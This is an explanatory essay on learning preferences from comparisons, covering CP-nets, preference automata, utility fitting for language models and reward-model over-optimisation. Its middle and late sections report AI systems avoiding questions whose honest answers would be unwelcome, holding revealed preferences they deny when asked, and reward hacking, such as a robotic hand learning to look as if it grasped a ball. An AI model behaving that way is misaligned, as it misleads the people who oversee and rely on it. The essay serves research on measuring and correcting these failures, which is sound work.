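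Learning an acyclic CP-net with r rules and e links from parents then takes at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e × log₂ n comparisons, with the logarithm again rounded up. Susan's six attributes take at most nine equivalence queries and six comparisons. If there were 1,000 attributes and the same three mattered, the maximum would still be nine equivalence queries, but it would rise to 20 comparisons.

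The questions should also be easier for people than REMAP's, because the two options always differ in only one attribute. Susan can answer an equivalence query without inspecting the CP-net. The robot lays out an outfit, and if she changes one item before leaving, that change is a counterexample. But this reveals only mistakes that affect the outfits the robot chooses, and one careless change can make the robot learn a false rule.

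### Separable and lexicographic preferences

A preference is separable if no attribute has parents. Separable preferences are enough for the garden example. A word's goal depends only on whether tulips come first and whether the robot pollinates at least two kinds of flower. The owner prefers "yes" on each, other things being equal. Words with two yeses meet goal p1, and words with none meet p4. Words with one yes meet p2 or p3, which are incomparable, as they should be.

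If the learner knows these two attributes and that the preference is separable, two comparisons are enough. Comparing td with dt determines the preference on the first attribute, and comparing td with t determines it on the second. The active learner for automata needed about a hundred comparisons as well as equivalence queries, but it didn't start with this knowledge.

Lang and Mengin, in *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, consider three ways in which a CP-net can be compatible with a set of comparisons. The choice can make a large difference even for separable preferences over yes-or-no attributes. Two natural requirements show this:

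- **The CP-net must imply every answer.** Each attribute on which the two options differ must then favour the winner. A computer can read off these requirements and check whether any of them conflict.
- **The CP-net must not imply the opposite of any answer.** Now at least one of the differing attributes must favour the winner. If every attribute must have a preferred value, deciding whether such a CP-net exists is NP-complete.

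The second problem is hard because it contains the logic problem that Lingg and colleagues used for automata. Each attribute stands for a variable, which is true if "yes" is the preferred value. If the winner has "yes" on three attributes where the loser has "no", at least one of the three variables must be true. If the winner has "no" and the loser "yes" on all three, at least one must be false. The first requirement, that the winner be no worse on any attribute, avoids this difficulty but rules out trade-offs.

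Someone with lexicographic preferences compares two options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if there is a tie, much as a dictionary orders words. *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues) also considers models in which the order of importance and the preferred values can depend on the values of more important attributes. For example, a buyer may always prefer laptops to desktops, then care most about colour when comparing laptops and about the DVD drive when comparing desktops.

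With ten yes-or-no attributes, a learner needs about 32 well-chosen comparisons if neither the order of importance nor the preferred values depend on other attributes. If the preferred values can depend on every more important attribute, it needs about 1,045 in the worst case. Sorting all 1,024 options without any such assumption would take at least about 8,800 comparisons.

### Learning from purchases

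In a paper also called *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Gimenez and Mengin (2024) learn from lists of products that people bought instead of from comparisons. Shops already have these lists. The method looks for the CP-net that minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the sales data encoded with it. The code for a product lists only the choices that the CP-net needs to fill in the rest correctly. A product that follows the usual preferences has a short code, so the method favours CP-nets that rank common purchases highly.

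If each attribute has few parents, the number of sales needed grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes. But finding the CP-net with the shortest average code is NP-complete. Gimenez and Mengin prove this by reduction from the minimum feedback arc set problem, which also made it hard to discard as few contradictory answers as possible. Their program therefore improves the network by adding, removing or reversing one link at a time, and may stop before it finds the best one.

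They tested the method on three sets of Renault car sales, with 44 to 87 attributes and about 15,000 to 27,000 cars each. The program went through each test car's attributes in random order and predicted each value from those already chosen. With a separate CP-net for each of three groups of similar cars, it was right 88.4, 88.9 and 92.8 per cent of the time. Bayesian networks, which model how likely different combinations are, did better on two of the sets but didn't finish within 72 hours on the largest. The CP-nets never took more than 3 milliseconds per recommendation.

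These figures measure how well the method predicts purchases, which also depend on advertising, special offers and what is in stock. The data don't identify the buyers, so each CP-net describes a group of customers and may not match any one person's preferences.

### What each family can express

The table assumes that the attributes are given and that the reward is a weighted sum of them.

| Preference | Linear reward | Separable CP-net | Acyclic CP-net | Conditional lexicographic order |
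|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small advantages outweigh a large one | yes | no | no | no |
| Two options are incomparable | no | yes | yes | no |
| The preferred shirt depends on the jacket | only with an extra feature | no | yes | yes |
| The shirt and pants should match, in either colour | only with an extra feature | no | no | no |

A preference automaton can express all four if it reads the attributes as a word of fixed length, though it may need many states.

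An acyclic CP-net cannot represent the last preference because the best shirt depends on the pants and the best pants depend on the shirt. If the attributes are instead the colour of the pants and whether the shirt matches them, a separable CP-net can represent the same preference with only one rule, that matching is better. However, someone has to choose the right attributes before learning begins.

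## Recovering the preferences of a language model

A language model doesn't get tired or remember its earlier answers as a person does, and it isn't limited to a few hundred comparisons an hour. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, ran three experiments on 20 models for about $800. Each model made roughly 2,500 choices, so a choice cost less than two cents, including the model's work on the task it chose. At two cents each, the 10,000 comparisons that would take the garden's owner nearly 28 hours would cost $200.

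Each question can start in a blank conversation, so the model can't copy an earlier answer. As with people, repeating a question doesn't correct persistent errors. It also adds little at temperature zero, where the model always gives its most probable answer.

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and some developers let users see these probabilities. A single question can then show that the model would answer "A" 51 per cent of the time. By the earlier bound, settling such a near tie reliably from the model's answers alone requires about 61,000 repetitions. This method fails if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability then depends on reasoning that differs from run to run.

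### Too many letters

Cheap questions don't make exact learning practical for ordinary text. With five states, three ranks and counterexamples of at most ten letters, REMAP's table has at most 1,500 words if the alphabet consists of three events. But a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there may be 100,000 different ones. If every token is a letter, Hsiung and colleagues' formula gives

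75 × 100,001 × 5 = 37,500,375 words

Even with one comparison per word, at two cents each, learning this five-state machine could cost $750,000.

A better algorithm could not avoid the problem entirely. The machine has 500,000 transitions, each of which can lead to any of five states, so there are about 5^500,000 possible machines. If all words are comparable, each comparison has only three possible answers. Any algorithm that identifies an arbitrary machine of this kind from comparisons alone therefore needs at least about 730,000 comparisons in the worst case.

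The learner first has to translate text into a few events. For a software agent, these might be asking for permission, deleting a file and reporting to the user. The learner treats each event as a letter, so a sequence of events is a word. It then turns each word into a description and asks the model which of two descriptions it prefers.

The resulting automaton is exact only for that translation. If the model prefers a polite description to a blunt one of the same events, no automaton over the events can represent that preference. Wording seems to matter, since Wang and colleagues found that models preferred to answer well-written questions and avoided obscene ones.

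Translating from text to events is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues had the 20 models label questions by 15 features, such as whether an honest answer would be unwelcome. The models' agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two labellers could therefore give the learner different words for the same text.

### Fitting a utility to each outcome

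The main attempts to recover language models' preferences fit a number, or utility, to each outcome in a fixed list, rather than using sequences of events. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak". Each question gave a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and required a one-letter reply. The model answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

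Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model's utilities for 500 outcomes using only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They first fitted utilities to random pairs. In each later round they added up to 500 pairs, favouring those whose outcomes had close utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. This still requires 179,300 answers per model, which would take a person about 500 hours at ten seconds each.

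Their formula differs from Bradley–Terry. Each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69 per cent of the time. The formula can therefore treat choices about some outcomes as noisier than choices about others.

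The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o predicted the preferred option in 92.0 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for coin flips. Both the fit and the transitivity improved as models became more capable.

The utilities also revealed preferences that a model may deny if asked directly. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

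A list of utilities for 500 outcomes doesn't give the utility of a 501st, but the model's internal activations can help predict it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from the activations that its description produces. For small models the predictions were near chance, but for larger ones they were almost as accurate as the separately fitted utilities.

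### Order effects and cycles

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it made a definite choice when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, which improved the fit for a wide range of language models.

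An even split could also mean that the model can't compare the two options. Slightly improving one of them might show whether they are incomparable or equally good. If $3,000 and the car are equally good, then $3,100 must be better than the car. If the model prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but still answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, then the car and $3,000 look incomparable. The test isn't conclusive, because the model may also be insensitive to small differences when the options are so unlike. The jump to $10,000 is too large to distinguish these explanations.

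Wang and colleagues also found large position effects in several models. They added a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate these effects and remove them from the preferences.

Language models that judge other models' answers have similar problems. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o tended to favour the answer presented first, though its preferences were less intransitive than those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Written reasoning made pairwise rankings more accurate but also more intransitive.

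*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity as a judge in all four scenarios, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo did so more often. GPT-4-Turbo's violations generally increased when the models it compared were closer in quality. Rewording the question may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

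Even rare cycles matter, because a single one stops the exact methods for fixed samples from working. Repeating the questions removes cycles that arise by chance, but not those in the model's underlying probabilities.

### Small changes to the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values* that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices may not fit new ones. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking the order with another language model, they kept 100 of these sets. They asked the model being tested to choose between each version and each of the same 30 statements. As a version becomes more desirable, the model should choose it over a given statement at least as often.

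On average over 16 model configurations, this held at every step of the ladder in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A model might therefore prefer the fifth version to the fourth but choose the fourth more often over some other option.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, had the lowest score, 10.1 per cent, even though its results were among the closest to a steadily rising curve. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model by its token probabilities, which can reveal dips too small to appear in 20 answers, so part of its low score may come from more precise measurement.

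The ladders also test harder comparisons. Two random outcomes from a ranking of 500 are about 167 places apart on average, whereas neighbouring versions of one outcome may be almost equally desirable. Utilities that predict 92 per cent of random pairs could still get many close pairs wrong.

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that coherence rises with model size. Reasoning before the answer had a larger effect, though not always a positive one:

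| Model | Ladders without a dip, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

### Choices with consequences

Models asked to choose between outcomes such as a kayak and lower global poverty do not receive what they choose, so Wang and colleagues made models perform the task they chose. The models chose between two questions to answer, two professional tasks to start, or a shorter and a longer version of the same task. As Mazeika and colleagues also found, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. But Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

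All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome, a preference that would be hard to learn from their own accounts of themselves. The effect averaged 310 Elo points, which means that, all else equal, a model would choose the other question about 86 per cent of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Three other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

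| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| outcome the model ranks high | outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| strong appeal to make an effort | no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote, although the other changes show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. A utility can therefore predict a model's choices between outcomes without predicting how well the model works to bring them about. A learned preference automaton could have the same limitation, because it too would describe only the kind of choice the learner asked about.

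### Extracting automata from neural networks

In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used queries to learn ordinary automata from neural networks. They applied L* to recurrent networks that they had trained to accept or reject words, and answered each membership query by running the network on the word. For equivalence queries, their program divided the network's internal states into a finite number of regions, which gave a second automaton to compare with the one from L*. If the two disagreed about a word, the program ran the network on it. If the automaton from L* was wrong, L* received the word as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the program split them.

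The random automata in the tests were small, with at most ten states and five letters. The method also found words that some networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their test sets.

A year later, the same researchers adapted L* to recurrent language models. The table contained next-token probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and two rows matched if their probabilities differed by no more than a fixed tolerance.

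None of this work produced a preference automaton for a language model, nor did the utility studies or the tests of REMAP and of Rahmani and Fu's algorithm. The field is also small. In their 2024 paper on Quintic, Hsiung and colleagues named only two earlier algorithms for learning automata from preferences.

A first attempt could cost less than $150. The active learner for the garden needed about a hundred comparisons, plus up to 264 for the random tests that replace equivalence queries. With 20 answers per comparison, that makes about 7,300 answers at two cents each.

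Deciding when two words are equally good would be harder. Suppose the learner treats them as equally good unless one wins more than 70 per cent of the time. If w beats x, x beats y and y beats z, each 60 per cent of the time, the learner puts all four words in one rank. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, w then beats z 77 per cent of the time, so w should rank above z. Any fixed tolerance can cause this problem, including the one for matching rows of probabilities. The learner can avoid it only if win rates are nearly even within each rank and decisive between ranks. The studies of language models' preferences did not test whether this holds for sequences of events.

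## Testing a learned model before relying on it

Rahmani and Fu could check their learned automata against the true one because they had written it themselves. When the preferences belong to a real person or a language model, the learned model can only be checked against more of their answers. Anyone who claims to have recovered a preference should therefore collect new comparisons and count how many the learned model gets wrong.

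### Three hundred fresh comparisons

If a model gets a share ε of comparisons wrong, its chance of making no mistake on n independent ones is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the bound for a model that passes without an error:

ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The right-hand side is roughly 3/n. For 300 comparisons it is 0.99 per cent, and a model with a higher error rate would pass less than one time in twenty. The test takes a person 50 minutes at ten seconds per comparison. A bound of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 comparisons, or more than eight hours. One error in 300 comparisons raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and three errors raise it to about 2.6 per cent.

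The bound applies to a single model chosen before the test. If a developer gives separate tests to ten models that each have an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, the developer would need to test each model on 528 comparisons.

The formula also assumes that the person answers correctly. If they slip on 1 per cent of answers, a perfect model would fail the test 95 per cent of the time, and people in the studies of repeated questions slipped far more often. If someone departs from their usual answer a fifth of the time, a perfect model of their usual answers will match only 80 per cent of new ones. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how consistently the person answers.

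The bound covers only comparisons drawn from the same distribution as the test, as with PAC learning and the random tests that replace equivalence queries. It doesn't cover the comparisons a planner makes, because a planner doesn't pick words at random.

### An error that a planner will find

In the bee-robot experiment, where each letter had probability 1/4, a random word begins with five daisies (ddddd) about 0.1 per cent of the time. Suppose a learned model is right about all other words but ranks every word that begins with ddddd at the top. Such a word actually meets p4, the owner's least favourite goal, or p2 if another kind of flower follows.

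The model can err only on comparisons that include one of these words. These make up at most 0.2 per cent of random comparisons, so the model passes the 300-comparison test at least 56 per cent of the time. But a planner that relies on the model will send the robot to five daisies whenever possible.

One wrong answer can cause such an error. If the owner mistakenly says that ddddd is better than td, and no other answer mentions ddddd, state merging gives ddddd its own rank above td.

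A longer random test would need more than 1,500 comparisons to catch the error with 95 per cent probability, and about 1.6 million for a ten-letter sequence. Having the owner judge the words the planner ranks highest takes far fewer comparisons. Here, comparing ddddd with td is enough to expose the error. The user of an automaton can also test one word for each state, ten in this case, though this misses errors that affect only some of the words leading to a state.

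The damage depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose a program draws some random words and keeps the one that the faulty model ranks highest:

| Words to choose from | Chosen word meets p1 | Chosen word begins with ddddd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 83% | 1% |
| 30 | 97% | 3% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 62% |

The model is very useful despite its error when there are up to about 30 words to choose from. Beyond that, adding more words makes the result worse, even though the model keeps ranking the chosen word higher.

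*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible outputs. The system originally produces the least acceptable one only 2 per cent of the time, but that output has the highest learned reward, so strong optimisation makes it more likely.

### Over-optimised reward models

Reward models show the same rise and fall in experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it in detail, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the table above.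 Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far the probabilities of answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score's gain followed

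- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average, though the true reward rises by less than the score.

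The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written criteria instead of comparisons. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

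### How far a given sample can take you

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer starts from a simple observation: M comparisons mention at most 2M answers. If the rewards of different answers are independent, the sample contains no information about any others, so the learner can at best pick the best of those 2M. For normally distributed rewards, the expected gain from doing so grows no faster than √(log M). A second argument limits the gain to a multiple of √K when the KL may be at most K. Together they give

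gain ≤ constant × √(min(log M, K))

The KL limit should therefore grow like log M. With best-of-n, twice as many comparisons justify choosing among about twice as many answers.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the best n, up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, while √M explained 80.3 per cent. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the data support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. Nobody has yet tested it with human labels or by training a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its outputs.

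The assumption of independent rewards is also pessimistic for preferences with a simple structure. For example, the active learner for the garden found the rank of every word, including words that appeared in no comparison.

### When an approximate model is good enough

Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount gets every reward wrong but still ranks the right answer first. In the garden, a model that treats the incomparable goals p2 and p3 as equally good gets 5.6 per cent of random comparisons wrong. It will almost certainly fail the 300-comparison test, yet a planner that uses it will still choose p1 whenever p1 is reachable. The error rate alone can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

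It may also help to optimise less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective tends to bring about catastrophic outcomes. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still yields valuable results. The table for the faulty garden model shows the same pattern, with the right amount at about 30 words. That amount is hard to find without access to the true preference. A common precaution is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward, but Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats the learned reward as uncertain and accounts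 for that uncertainty during optimisation.

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly, because people then judge the kind of answers that optimisation produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this. In each round, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model compared the answers, a proxy learned from the comparisons, and the language model trained against the proxy. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods, though, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four with every design.

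Gao and colleagues had predicted that each added round would help less. If k rounds split a fixed total distance d, their formula adds βd log k to the final gold score, so the second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

This evidence supports using approximate models as long as someone keeps checking them where they are used. But it is weaker than it looks because both experiments used another reward model in place of a person, and that model may make the same mistakes as the proxies.

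The choice of test pairs matters for the same reason. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes, training applies a reward model only to the policy's own outputs, so accuracy on a benchmark of other outputs may mislead. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much a language model improved, and accuracy on examples from the training prompts was a better guide. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they give a score. These did better than others on validation tasks, but often did worse when used to train a policy. However, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a finding that, among several such measures, accuracy on human preferences best predicts the outcome of training. Held-out comparisons are therefore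 still useful, but they should include outputs from the system that the model will steer.

### What no number of comparisons can settle

Two reward functions can agree on every comparison and still lead to different actions. Suppose one gives 10 points for p1, 9 for p2 and 0 for p4, and another gives 10, 1 and 0. Both put the goals in the same order. A robot must choose between a safe route that is certain to meet p2 and a risky one that meets p1 or p4 with equal probability. The risky route has an expected score of 5 under both functions, but the safe route scores 9 under the first and 1 under the second. A robot maximising its expected score would therefore take the safe route with the first function and the risky route with the second.

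Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Error-free comparisons reveal only an order, which isn't enough to determine the best policy when chance affects the outcome. A preference automaton has the same limitation because it contains only an order. Asking the owner to compare gambles, such as the safe and the risky route, can supply the missing information. With enough of these comparisons, the remaining ambiguity no longer affects which policy is best in that environment.

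Noisy answers can contain more information than perfect ones. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, p1 beats p2 about 73 per cent of the time under the first reward function and almost always under the second, so you can infer the size of the difference in reward from the frequencies. This works only if the noise has that form, and Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the size of the difference.

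A change of environment can make the learned reward ambiguous again. If no route in one garden includes a step from the orchids to the tulips, comparing routes there doesn't determine the reward for that step in another garden. The problem is worse for rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour, because the expected reward of an action can be anything wherever the action has different effects in the new environment.

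### What the annotators noticed

People can also judge something other than what the model is meant to capture. An owner who sees only the final count of flowers will call td and dt equally good, however much the order matters to her. New comparisons won't reveal the mistake if she again sees only the final count.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a milder version, in which people see everything but attend to only part of it. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may watch the laptop and forget how close the mug comes to a person. In the paper's model, each feature's influence on a choice is its weight in the person's reward multiplied by the attention it gets. The answers depend only on this product, so a feature the person doesn't care about looks the same as one they didn't notice.

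One robot uses earlier demonstrations to detect neglected features, chooses questions about those features, and tells the person what to focus on. In simulations with few questions, choosing them this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. In a user study, the questions and the instructions each improved the recovered reward, and they worked better together. However, telling people to focus on a feature may lead them to give it more weight than they otherwise would.

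Labelers' false beliefs are harder to correct than their inattention. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They warn that their experiments leave out this kind of error, because the labels come from a gold model, which stands in for human labelers and is correct by definition. A partial check is to repeat some comparisons with another camera angle, more time or more background information, and see whether the answers change.

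### What to report

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing a trained system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, since a high reward-model score is not enough. A report on a learned preference model should also state:

- whose answers it rests on, what those people saw, and whether they could answer "equally good" or "incomparable";
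- whether the claim is that the model fits the sample, is the smallest that does, matches the true preference, or predicts new comparisons;
- how many fresh comparisons it faced, where they came from, how many it got wrong, and how many other models the developers tested;
- how often people gave the same answer when asked again;
- how people judged the outputs that a planner or trained policy chose with the model, and how strong the optimisation was;
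- which different models would fit the answers equally well, and in which environments nobody has tested this one.
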